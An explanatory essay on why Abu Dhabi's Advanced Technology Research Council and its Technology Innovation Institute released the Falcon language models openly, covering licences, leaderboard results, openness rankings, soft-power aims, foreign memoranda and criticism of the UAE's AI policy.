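# Why Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council gave away its Falcon AI models

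## What the council released and what it hoped to gain

Falcon is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), began training the first model in December 2022. Between May and September 2023, it put Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B online for anyone to download for free. The emirate's government had paid for the work, and its officials have since given several reasons for releasing the models.

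### The council and its institute

The money and direction came from the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which has set the Abu Dhabi government's research priorities since 2020. It had 1,417 employees in 2024, according to EARTO's member profile, *Advanced Technology Research Council*. ATRC's *Our Structure* lists three bodies under it. TII does applied research in ten centres, which cover cryptography, quantum technology and propulsion as well as AI. ASPIRE runs research programmes and competitions. VentureOne commercialises TII's inventions by licensing them or building startups around them.

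VentureOne helps "monetize intellectual property" from TII's centres, according to ATRC's *About VentureOne*. So the council already had a channel for selling a language model when it decided to give one away.

Perrigo reported in TIME in March 2024 that Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, made that decision. Al Bannai came from business and started out importing smartphones to the Middle East in the early 2000s, according to TIME's September 2024 profile. Thomas notes in *Man on a Mission* that he also advises the UAE's president. At the time of the first release, Al Bannai chaired EDGE, a defence technology group founded by Abu Dhabi's government.

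### What "open" means

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The "40B" in Falcon-40B stands for 40 billion parameters. A model with more parameters is usually more capable and more expensive to train and run.

The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send in requests, usually for a fee. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and train it further on their own data. "Open source" is a stronger term, and people disagree about whether releasing the weights alone is enough to qualify. The checklist in OSAI Index's *Falcon* also covers documentation and whether approved licences apply to the training data and code. TII published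 more than the weights, including a 600-billion-token extract from a web dataset of about 5 trillion tokens, but it left a lot out. It called Falcon-40B "open source" and Falcon-180B, which had a more restrictive licence, "open access".

### Three models, two releases

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for the first generation. It measures computing work in petaflop-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day.

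| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | May 2023 | May 2023 | September 2023 |
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Nvidia A100 chips | 384 | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| Petaflop-days | 730 | 2,800 | 43,500 |

TII announced the 40B model on 15 March 2023 but did not release its weights until 25 May. It released Falcon-180B on 6 September.

Press accounts tend to treat the two releases as one. Perrigo's article describes a single Falcon model, which TII trained on 4,000 chips and released "last September", and which became a sensation. The chip count and the month match Falcon-180B. But Falcon-40B had already topped a widely watched ranking in May, and training it took about a fifteenth as much computation. TII therefore needed much less computation to attract its first burst of attention than these accounts suggest.

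Perrigo puts the training cost at "several million dollars", which is probably low for the larger model. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) gives about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly ten weeks with all 4,096 chips running. The cost would be several million only if TII paid around a dollar per chip-hour or less, which would be a good price for the Amazon cloud capacity it rented. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that.

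Sources also differ on the size of the team, though every count is small. Al Bannai says 25 people. In March 2023 Warner, in *'Cheaper and faster' ChatGPT rival being built in Abu Dhabi*, mentioned the project's leader, Ebtesam Almazrouei, and a dozen collaborators. The paper has fourteen authors and credits the main training runs to three of them, Baptiste Pannier, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow. *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup* (Kahn, 2024) reported that these three went on to found the startup Adaptive.

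### What the leaderboard measured

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download, ran the ranking in question, the Open LLM Leaderboard. It ordered open models by their average score on four tests, which TII's *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) lists:

- ARC, a set of grade-school science questions
- HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 fields of knowledge
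- TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model's answers are true

First place on 29 May meant the highest average score on these four tests among models that anyone could download. The ranking did not include GPT-4 or other closed models, and none of the tests covered programming, Arabic or usefulness in conversation.

Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?* reported that researchers soon questioned the result because Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to scoring code. The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, while the test's original program compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. Falcon-40B beat the largest LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters, by 52.7 to 48.8 under the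 leaderboard's method. Under the original method, it trailed that model by 55.8 to 63.6 and also scored below the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. A third program, from Stanford, ranked the models in much the same order as the original.

That difference of nearly 12 points on one test changes a four-test average by about 3 points. Falcon-180B later took first place by a smaller margin, scoring 68.74 against 67.35 for Meta's Llama 2, according to KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023). Hugging Face changed its MMLU scoring to match the original, and in 2024 replaced the tests with ones harder to pass and harder to game, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

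The Falcon models did less well on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks and includes closed models. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* ranks the model fourth of the ten it tracked at release, with a score of 91 against 102 for Meta's open model of February 2023. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* ranks the larger model sixth of 23, with a score of 107 against 110 for an open model that Stability AI had released that July. Both Falcons were strong open models for their time. They were "the best" on one leaderboard, but that may have been enough for a government that wanted attention, because it was the leaderboard everyone was watching.

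### The reasoning in four premises

An organisation's theory of change is the chain of causes by which it expects its actions to produce the results it wants. ATRC's officials gave their reasons piecemeal in interviews and press releases, in some cases after the models had succeeded. The chain below is a reconstruction from those remarks, not a strategy the council published.

1. A small team with state money can train a competitive model. "With 25 people, we did that," Al Bannai told Perrigo for the article of March 2024. TII had made a version of the claim before it released anything. On 15 March 2023, in TII's *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023), it said that the 40B model matched Chinchilla, a model from Google's DeepMind, with 40 percent of the training compute. The team saved labour on data: it filtered web pages and removed duplicates by software,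 and found in small trials that such text could do as well as collections that people had curated. Almazrouei and colleagues report an MMLU score of 70.6 for Falcon-180B, against 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.5 for GPT-4. That is competitive, if a step behind the front. But "small" describes only the headcount. By TII's own account, Falcon-180B took four times the computing resources of Llama 2, which it beat narrowly.

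2. A free release brings notice and use that a paid product would not. The official case for this dates from 25 May 2023, when the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced that the 40B weights were open. Developers, it argued, prefer models whose weights they can get, because they can adapt them better, and most such models were off limits to businesses. Al Bannai gave a simpler reason that day in Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023): "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI." Neither statement compares a free Falcon with a paid one. That step is an inference, though an easy one to make about a newcomer that would have had to sell against OpenAI. Others in the industry were betting the same way. The National (2023) set the release beside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: "The platform that will win will be the open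 one."

3. Notice turns into credibility, and credibility brings recruits and partners. Al Bannai reasoned that good free models would "bolster the UAE's credibility and attract talent", in the words of TIME's September 2024 profile. TII had put the diplomatic half of this more grandly on 29 May 2023, when it said that Falcon had won the UAE "a seat at the table" in generative AI. A later article, TII's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*, describes accessible AI as "a tool of soft power", meaning influence by attraction, without force or payment. The interest in recruits is older than Falcon, since the government founded ATRC partly to make Abu Dhabi "a destination for global talent". For partners there was a concrete mechanism. With the May release TII invited proposals for uses of the model, and VentureOne offered computing power to the best of them, so that people with promising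 ideas would come forward by themselves.

4. These gains repay the cost. The plainest statement is Perrigo's paraphrase from March 2024: if the model was as good as the team believed, the boost to the country's reputation would be "all the return the government needed". In May 2023 the council's position was less pure. VentureOne was looking for projects to back, and TII at first asked a fee of businesses that earned more than $1 million from Falcon, as *Falcon Ascends* notes. It dropped the fee six days after the release, with TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023).

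The claim about cost is the hardest to judge, because reputation has no market price and because the answer depends on whether we are judging the decision to train the models or the decision to release them. Once TII had trained a model, releasing it free cost the council only what it might have earned by selling access, which may not have been much for an unknown laboratory. A modest gain in standing would justify the release, but justifying the training would take a larger gain, especially for Falcon-180B. TII was already working on that model by 29 May 2023, and Almazrouei and colleagues say that training for the whole series ended in the first half of that year. The council had therefore committed itself to the more expensive model before it could know how much it would gain from the cheaper one.

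### The public-benefit argument

Officials also gave reasons for the release that were unrelated to any benefit to Abu Dhabi. In TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (6 September 2023), Al Bannai said that no "select few" should have control over people's privacy or over what AI does to humanity. Almazrouei and colleagues argue at the end of their paper that widespread exchange of ideas has sped up technical and economic progress in the past, and that open models let a broader community build on the work and improve its safety and reliability.

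A company or university that downloads Falcon avoids the cost of training a model from scratch and no longer depends on a supplier that could raise prices, withdraw the service or read what users type. Al Bannai told Reuters in May 2023 that when others run the model themselves, "we don't have access to the data".

This argument depends on the model being good and on people using it, but not on anyone thinking better of the UAE. A release could therefore achieve one aim without the other. A model that topped a ranking but went unused would help the country's reputation and do little for access. If thousands of firms built on a model without caring where it came from, the release would serve access but do little for the UAE's reputation.

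The wish to share Falcon also seems to have come later. In its March 2023 announcement TII called Falcon a "proprietary LLM" that advanced the UAE's "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI the state could run without a foreign supplier. "Proprietary" may have meant little more than "our own", but Warner's report from the same week does not mention a free download. It describes a plan to offer the model to government bodies, startups and private companies so that the economy would rely less on the big technology firms. Ten weeks later the weights were online. In March the aim was to make the UAE less dependent on a few large suppliers, and by September it was to do the same for everyone.

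## Free access and an alternative to closed American models

TII usually calls wider access "democratization". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people who use the word may mean any of four aims: more people using AI, more people developing it, a wider spread of the profits, or a public say in decisions about it. A free download helps with some of these much more than with others.

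Like Abu Dhabi, AI researchers often use the word "democratise" loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 59 percent of papers that mentioned democratising something did not explain how this would happen, and 75 percent gave no goal. The stated goals were mostly wider access and use.

Falcon's release mainly widened use, since anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. By early 2024 the models had passed 43 million downloads on Hugging Face, according to GFCC, a network of national competitiveness councils. The number of users is certainly much smaller, because one developer's servers can download the same model repeatedly. A download also does little for someone who can't program, and Seger and colleagues include simple interfaces and help with integration among the ways to widen use.

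The release also helped outsiders develop AI, but they could only build on finished models. OpenLLM-France, a group that makes French-language models, built one on Falcon-7B, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Claire*. BLOOM, an open model funded by the French government, involved outsiders much earlier in its development. Seger and colleagues report that more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year producing the model, which works in 46 languages.

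Free models spread the profits from AI only partly. A firm that builds a product on a royalty-free model keeps some of the money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. But Seger and colleagues mean sharing profits more broadly, such as through taxes or binding promises to donate windfall profits, and a free licence gives no share to people who have no product to sell.

The release did not give the public a say in decisions about AI. Al Bannai decided to release Falcon, and TII writes the terms. Seger and colleagues consider giving the public a say the most important of the four aims, because the public might choose to restrict some systems. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives two early examples of public involvement, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so a closed developer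 can do more to involve the public than an open one.

### From a 10 percent fee to a general licence

Before TII dropped its royalty in May 2023, its first licence for Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B also required anyone who expected to earn revenue from the models, however little, to apply for permission first (TII 2023). TII could set the royalty case by case, but the default was 10 percent of attributable revenue above $1 million a year. A firm that earned $3 million from Falcon in a year would have owed $200,000.

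Non-commercial users who passed on a modified Falcon had to use the same licence and supply the "source" of their changes, which TII defined to include training datasets. TII released Falcon without most of its own training data, so it required them to disclose more than it did. The launch announcement, which CXO Insight ME carried, still called the model open source and described the licence as built on the principles of Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a work without asking or paying.

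On 31 May 2023, TII moved Falcon-40B to the unmodified Apache 2.0 licence, citing "global demand for inclusive access to AI". This is the most permissive licence it has used for a major Falcon model.

TII went back to a licence of its own for Falcon-180B that September. Most users owed no royalty, but they needed TII's permission, under a separate agreement, to offer the model to others as a hosted service through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to a model on someone else's machines). TII exempted products that used the model in the background, so a company could build a legal chatbot on Falcon-180B and sell it.

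The licence's hosting clause mattered more than it would have for a small model, because few organisations could run 180 billion parameters on their own machines and many developers would have needed a hosting company. TII gave no reason for the clause. It may have wanted a share of what cloud companies would earn, or to keep that business for itself. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) pointed out that Falcon-180B was one of the few strong models built with public money. That makes the clause harder to reconcile with the talk of access for all, although the public money was Abu Dhabi's.

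TII left the clause out of its 2024 licences. The general licence that TII (2024) issued in December is royalty-free and has no revenue threshold. TII's *Falcon-H1-7B-Base*, the model card for a 2025 release, gives the model's licence as the "Falcon-LLM License". Users must credit TII in public statements about anything they build, pass the licence on to others and follow an acceptable use policy.

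TII's short *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) forbids breaking the law, exploiting or harming "minors and/or living beings", spreading verifiably false information in order to harm people, and defaming, disparaging or harassing others. Read literally, the ban on harming living beings covers pest-control products, and the ban on disparaging others might cover a harsh book review. TII presumably intends neither, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the literal wording.

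TII can also change the policy at any time, and users must follow the latest version. The licence calls the copyright grant "perpetual" and "irrevocable" but makes it subject to the licence's other terms, including the policy, so TII can narrow what people may lawfully do with the model even though it can't take the model back. So far there is little sign that it has tightened the rules, since TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), written for Falcon-180B, has the same four prohibitions.

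Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, from 2025, described Falcon as free of "fees or restrictions". Falcon is free of fees but does carry restrictions, which the article itself mentions later. Users must credit TII and meet ethical and legal conditions, and TII can update the terms. The article's contrast between Falcon and Meta's Llama 3, which carried commercial restrictions, is better supported.

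For people who can't run a model themselves, TII offers a Falcon mobile app, which it controls even though the model weights are free to download. Under the app's November 2025 terms, TII owns the outputs, can suspend accounts and, subject to privacy settings, can use what people type to improve its models. Users may not resell the app or use it to train a competing service.

### What outsiders can inspect

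A licence settles what people may do with a model. It does not tell them how the developer made it. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) argue that openness comes in degrees and has several parts, and they call weights "the most inscrutable component" of a model. They run the European Open Source AI Index at Radboud University in the Netherlands, which checks each part separately. For Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, OSAI Index records the following:

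| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Weights (base and instruction-tuned) | Available |
| Training data for the base model | Small sample only |
| Instruction-tuning data | Described in the preprint |
| Training code | None found |
| Documentation of the code | None found |
| Hardware used | Described in the preprint |
| Preprint | Published |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None found |
| Model card | Comprehensive |
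| Datasheet (a standard description of a dataset) | None found |
| Software package | Earlier version only |
| Open API | None found |
| Licence | Not an open licence |

The finding on training data may not describe Falcon-H1 well, because it is based on a description of the Falcon models that mentions RefinedWeb, the web dataset used for the first generation. It is otherwise clear enough that TII gives people the finished model and a good account of it, but not what they would need to recreate it.

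Falcon has fallen in the index, from 44th of 99 text models for openness in July 2025, when the entry covered Falcon 3, to 84th of 123 by August 2026, when it covered Falcon-H1. The exact positions don't mean much, because ties are likely and the index revises its entries, but Falcon has clearly moved from the middle of the list to the lower half. The French model built on Falcon-7B, whose makers had published their fine-tuning data, stood 62nd.

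Another Abu Dhabi institute has been much more open with its models. On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that he wanted to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like". According to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the release included the training data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

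At launch this was not quite true. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, wrote the next day that the licence was plain Apache 2.0 but the promised training data was still missing. MBZUAI's announcement quoted one of the institute's directors as saying that every model came with its training data. But according to the model card for the smallest, MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, the data or recipe, and the code, "will be made public". By mid-November Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, listed the pre-training data, training logs, code and checkpoints from every stage as part of the release, along with the software that had produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

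With material like this, a researcher can check whether benchmark questions leaked into the training text, or trace a flaw in the model's behavior to the stage at which it appeared. Falcon's users can test how the model behaves but mostly have to guess why. A government-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi can evidently publish all this, so TII seems to have chosen not to, possibly for good reasons. One may be copyright in the scraped text.

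### The Falcon Foundation

TII did promise outsiders a share in decisions. On 13 February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, it launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit for open-source generative AI, and committed $300 million to fund projects. According to TII's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'* (2024), the foundation would bring together developers, universities and companies, provide computing resources, help adapt Falcon to particular industries and encourage "cooperative decision-making among the contributors".

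Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* compared the plan to the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system. According to the article, Falcon's advantages included funding for continued development and a likely customer in Abu Dhabi's government, whose strict requirements would make Falcon easier to sell to other governments. The article also argued that a technical standard's success depends as much on the community around it as on the technology. Falcon would therefore need large technology suppliers to build on it, but they could choose Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral instead.

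As part of the plan, TII's grant scheme, *The Falcon Ambassador's Program*, invites university researchers and AI practitioners to propose projects of three to nine months that would improve Falcon, and rewards the best with computing power. This helps with development because many academics lack computing power. But TII's own team picks the winners, so outsiders don't share in the decisions.

The licences are better evidence of who is in charge. TII issued three new licences after the foundation's launch, in May, August and December 2024, and none of them gives the foundation a role. TII hosts the use policy, can revise it without consulting anyone, and reviews requests to change the wording of the credit line. The foundation may well have paid for useful work, and $300 million would cover a lot of it, but contributors have no more formal power over the terms of use than they had before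 the foundation existed.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) argues that a model with open weights but closed data and training code is "a revocable gift", which its owner can withdraw at any time. This is partly right, because TII could stop publishing Falcon, and nobody outside TII could train its successor without the data and code. But TII can't delete the copies people already have.

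People who oppose open release on safety grounds worry about those copies. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous use can block it for everyone at once. If somebody retrains Falcon to write fraudulent emails and runs it on a private server, TII cannot shut it down and will probably never know. Seger and colleagues argue more generally that open sharing allows malicious use and modification, and that controls on it are hard to enforce. They give the example of drug-discovery software, which benefits a fairly small group of researchers but could also help someone design a toxin.

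Developers that held back their work in this period often gave misuse as the reason. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and others case by case, partly to "prevent misuse". Google withheld the code for a technique that copies artistic styles. Neither restriction lasted, as LLaMA leaked within about a week and one person reproduced Google's technique in 11 days. Seger and colleagues take this as a reason to be realistic about half-closed releases. The LLaMA leak also weakens the case against releasing Falcon-40B. By May 2023 anyone who wanted to misuse a model of that quality could already find LLaMA, so withholding Falcon would have prevented little. This argument is weaker for more capable models, because the first laboratory to release a new and dangerous capability can't point to an earlier leak.

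The usual defence of openness is that outsiders find flaws the developer missed. Almazrouei and colleagues make this argument in the Falcon paper, and Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, links openness to transparency and "responsible adoption" in Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*. The argument is good but limited, because finding a flaw in downloaded weights does not fix the copies in circulation. Outsiders can examine a model much more thoroughly if they have its data and training code as well as its weights, so the argument is stronger for K2 Horizon than for Falcon.

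Hakim Hacid, TII's chief researcher, told Rest of World that the institute uses human feedback in training, removes harmful content and works with international AI safety organisations. These steps happen before release, when they can be effective. He also mentioned tools to observe how people use Falcon and prevent misuse, which could work in TII's app but not when someone runs the weights offline.

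In May 2024, TII and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a framework that set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. A developer of open-weight models has to make that decision before release, because release cannot be reversed. TII's acceptable use policy restricts what users may do, but does not commit TII to withholding a model that is too dangerous.

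### Falcon among other open models

Al Bannai said in The National, "We are disrupting LLM access". In May 2023, OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed, and Meta had not licensed LLaMA for business use. Falcon-40B, under Apache 2.0, gave companies a model they could legally download and use commercially, which none of the three offered at that quality.

By late 2026 there are many alternatives. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Mistral and Google also release weights, and Amazon released those of its Ergo model in December 2026 (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT OSS, ranked 61st in the index, well above Falcon. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 with commercial restrictions, according to a forum post, *Open source in the AI age*. Falcon's licence may therefore still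 suit some businesses better than Meta's, but this advantage is narrower than the one it had in 2023.

Rest of World reported that experts found Chinese releases confusing and thought they gave foreign users little information, unlike Falcon. The index supports this for only some Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen ranked 118th, far below Falcon, but DeepSeek's R1 ranked 66th, its V3.2 ranked 74th, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 ranked 82nd, just above Falcon. Europe's Mistral Large 3 was lower, at 96th. Falcon is about as open as the average well-known model, and the most open models come mostly from universities and research groups.

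Falcon also no longer stands out as Abu Dhabi's strongest open model. TII has turned to small models, while 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points*, reported that MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 30 points above its predecessor. The original Falcon-40B now ranks 229th of the 248 models that Epoch AI tracks. Falcon is more distinctive in Arabic. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that Falcon-H1 Arabic led the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, and Aaraj argues that models trained mainly on English often miss Arabic's nuances and many dialects.

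This competition is good for anyone who only wants a capable model outside the control of OpenAI or Google, and Falcon's early release may have helped bring it about. It is less good for TII, since a company that adopted Falcon because it was free can move to Qwen or K2 Horizon without cancelling a contract. Peter Pugh-Jones of the American software company Confluent told Rest of World that support for open projects "can shift quickly when something newer or better emerges".

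## Reputation, influence abroad and recruitment

When officials say Falcon has added to the UAE's soft power, or influence by attraction, they may mean that it drew attention to the country, led people to trust the country, or changed what other governments did. Evidence for one of these effects is often weak evidence for the others.

### Notice

Al Bannai expected the gain in reputation to repay the cost of training, and he thinks Falcon made the UAE known for AI. In February 2024, he asked TIME how many people two years earlier "would refer to UAE on the map of AI."

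The best outside witness is Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face in Germany. He told Perrigo that the UAE had not been well known for training models, but that "by more or less the next day" people in his field knew that it could train them, and that it released them and published the research. Schmid's employer benefits when laboratories release open models, but he was well placed to see what developers were discussing.

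Some policy analysts noticed Falcon before anyone could download it. On 23 May 2023, two days before TII released the weights, Carchidi and Soliman (*The technical is geopolitical*, 2023) cited the 40B model as a sign of the UAE's progress and argued for closer cooperation with the United States. They were impressed that TII had apparently got good quality from a model much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3. They relied only on TII's announcement in March, when TII still called the model proprietary. So Falcon would have won some attention even if it had stayed closed, at least in Washington. Openness probably mattered more to developers like Schmid, who could test the model and might have ignored an unknown laboratory that only published its own scores.

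The credit seems to have gone to the country more than to TII. In *Beyond Techwashing*, a critical essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Al Khatib wrongly attributes Falcon to G42, a separate AI company in Abu Dhabi. The mistake does the government little harm if it mainly wants people to think of the UAE, but it is worse for TII, which wants researchers to apply for jobs there.

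### Trust

Schmid's remarks suggest that developers came to trust TII's technical ability. That is different from trusting the UAE's intentions, where the trust of American officials mattered most because they decide which countries can buy the best AI chips.

In autumn 2023, soon after TII released Falcon-180B, G42 was trying to buy Nvidia's latest processors. The CIA feared that the technology would reach China, according to Worldcrunch, and G42's data centres were full of equipment from China's Huawei. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It also scrapped Chinese hardware that one of its representatives valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and later that year the US government reportedly approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated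 data centre in the UAE.

The scholars still advised caution. G42's Chinese investments had reportedly gone to another Abu Dhabi fund, Lunate, and the UAE's national security adviser oversees both. A state-owned telecoms company was also still working with Huawei.

G42 is not part of ATRC, and these doubts were not about Falcon. Giving Falcon away could hardly have settled them, because it is no evidence of where a shipment of chips will end up.

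TII also spends money directly on goodwill. Worldcrunch reported that guests at its AI conference in November 2024 received business-class flights, private chauffeurs, nights in luxury hotels and a barbecue in a minister's garden. Philip Torr of Oxford University, one of the experts quoted from the event, said that European governments "would do well to learn from" the Emirates. He may well have thought so without the hospitality, but if soft power means attraction without payment, it is hard to say how much of the goodwill at such an event was due to Falcon.

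### Three memoranda

TIME reported in September 2024 that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had made deals with the UAE to use its models. All three had signed memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions and impose few obligations.

ATRC (2024) says Serbia agreed to support the adoption of Falcon, explore joint work on products built with it and encourage Serbian organisations to join the Falcon Foundation. According to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia, UAE sign memorandum of understanding in field of artificial intelligence*, Ana Brnabić, then Serbia's prime minister, said the purpose was to let research institutes and startups use the model. Anyone could already download and use Falcon, so the memorandum could only help them in other ways, such as through technical help from ATRC.

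São Paulo and Uzbekistan agreed to "explore and drive" the adoption of Falcon. ATRC's *São Paulo State signs landmark collaboration with UAE's Advanced Technology Research Council* (2024) and Zawya's *Uzbekistan, UAE's Advanced Technology Research Council to accelerate Falcon AI adoption* use almost identical wording, so ATRC probably worked from a template. Both announcements also advertise AI71, the company ATRC set up to sell Falcon-based products, as a supplier to "both companies and countries", which suggests that ATRC wanted customers as well as prestige.

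Serbia has since started work on its own model. In April 2026 Mihailo Jovanović, who had signed the Falcon memorandum as a minister and now runs the government's IT office, signed an agreement with 11 institutions and media organisations to develop a national Serbian-language model. He said in UNDP's *Cooperation Protocol on the Development of a National Large Language Model* (2026) that one aim was to "remain independent of foreign systems and technologies". The announcement does not mention Falcon. In July he told the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2026) that the work was under way.

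Serbia plans to train the model on supercomputers in the country. The day after Jovanović signed the agreement, an American diplomat helped launch a second Serbian supercomputer with Nvidia technology and said it confirmed a new era in relations between the two countries, according to Tanjug's *Titolo* (2026). In HPC Serbia's *Serbia builds its AI future through European partnerships*, the researcher Marija Mitrović Dankulov singled out France among Serbia's foreign partners and expected Serbia to use the French model Mistral. Serbia might still adapt an existing open model instead of starting from scratch. That model could in principle be Falcon, but there is no sign that it will be.

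Uzbekistan was also planning a national model by August 2025. One reason, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to develop national AI language model to preserve cultural identity* (2025), was that systems like ChatGPT may distort Uzbek history, including the reputation of the conqueror Amir Temur. The first Falcon models, which TII trained mostly on English web pages, would presumably have the same problem. Uzbekistan still kept working with the UAE. UzDaily reported that the two countries were running a training scheme called One Million AI Leaders, which may well give the UAE more influence in Uzbekistan than Falcon has.

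There is no public sign that Uzbekistan or São Paulo put Falcon into a government service. São Paulo state also agreed to a six-month trial of a surveillance system from the Abu Dhabi defence group EDGE, with smart cameras and drones in the city centre, according to ANBA's *Emirati defense company partners with São Paulo state*. The state might therefore have signed the Falcon memorandum for the sake of its wider relationship with Abu Dhabi.

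These agreements show that Falcon helped ATRC get meetings with foreign governments, but not that it changed what those governments did. Giving the model away may even have made influence harder to gain. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise the price or threaten to cut a customer off, but Abu Dhabi has no such leverage over a government that has downloaded Falcon.

### A neutral supplier

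The UAE's ambition goes beyond these three agreements. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* that the country wanted to supply those that cannot develop AI themselves. Axios added that this would put the UAE in competition with China's "Digital Silk Road" and might give it more freedom to diverge from American foreign policy. Hacid, TII's chief researcher, told Worldcrunch that Falcon frees the Emirates from dependence on "foreign algorithms" and that the next aim was to "propagate this infrastructure throughout the region". Versions in Hindi, Farsi, Swahili and Urdu were on the way. Falcon appeals to buyers because it is a capable model from neither the United States nor China.

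Hacid's case for Falcon, that the Emirates should not depend on foreign algorithms, also gives countries such as Serbia a reason not to depend on Falcon. Jovanović gave much the same reason for building a Serbian model. Open weights weaken this objection because a government can run and alter its own copy, though it would still need Abu Dhabi for the next version.

Abu Dhabi, in turn, needs the United States. Almazrouei and colleagues trained the first Falcon models on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, and wrote their own training software partly to use cheaper Amazon machines with slower connections between the chips. In May 2025 TII and AI71 announced they would work with Amazon's cloud business to distribute Falcon more widely (Amazon, 2025). That same month President Trump said a new agreement would create a path for the UAE to get some of the most advanced American chips (Cyprus Mail,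 *UAE launches Arabic language AI model as Gulf race gathers pace*, 2025), though an American president could presumably cut off that access later.

Emirati officials have been fairly open about siding with the U.S. on AI. Al Olama said in June 2024 that he expected "complete alignment between the UAE and the U.S.," and a government strategist told CSIS, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." That is a reasonable policy for a small country that needs chips, but it isn't neutral. A foreign government that has already downloaded Falcon can keep running it whatever Washington decides, but it might wait a long time for a successor if Washington restricted chip exports to the UAE.

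### Political criticism

Al Khatib treats the UAE's AI policy as an extension of its security apparatus. Most of her evidence concerns the country in general: restrictions on trade unions and speech, the abuse of migrant workers, spyware, and military and technological ties with Israel. The CSIS paper cites similar reporting about DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm linked to covert hacking and the surveillance of journalists and activists. G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. None of this evidence concerns how TII built or released Falcon.

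On Falcon itself, she argues that the UAE uses "openness" as a marketing term, and points to the Falcon-180B licence, which restricted hosting. This criticism is fair for Falcon-180B but not for Falcon-40B, which by then had an ordinary open-source licence. She also argues that talk of openness hides the power of companies such as G42, but this is less convincing for Falcon, which G42 did not make. Her worry about manipulated Arabic text in training data concerns Jais, an Arabic model that G42 developed.

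The general criticism still matters for the reputational argument. Benchmarks can't settle whether a better image for the UAE is a good thing. Al Bannai counts it as a return on the money. Someone who agrees with Al Khatib about the government would count it as a harm, which would be greater the more effective Falcon was as publicity.

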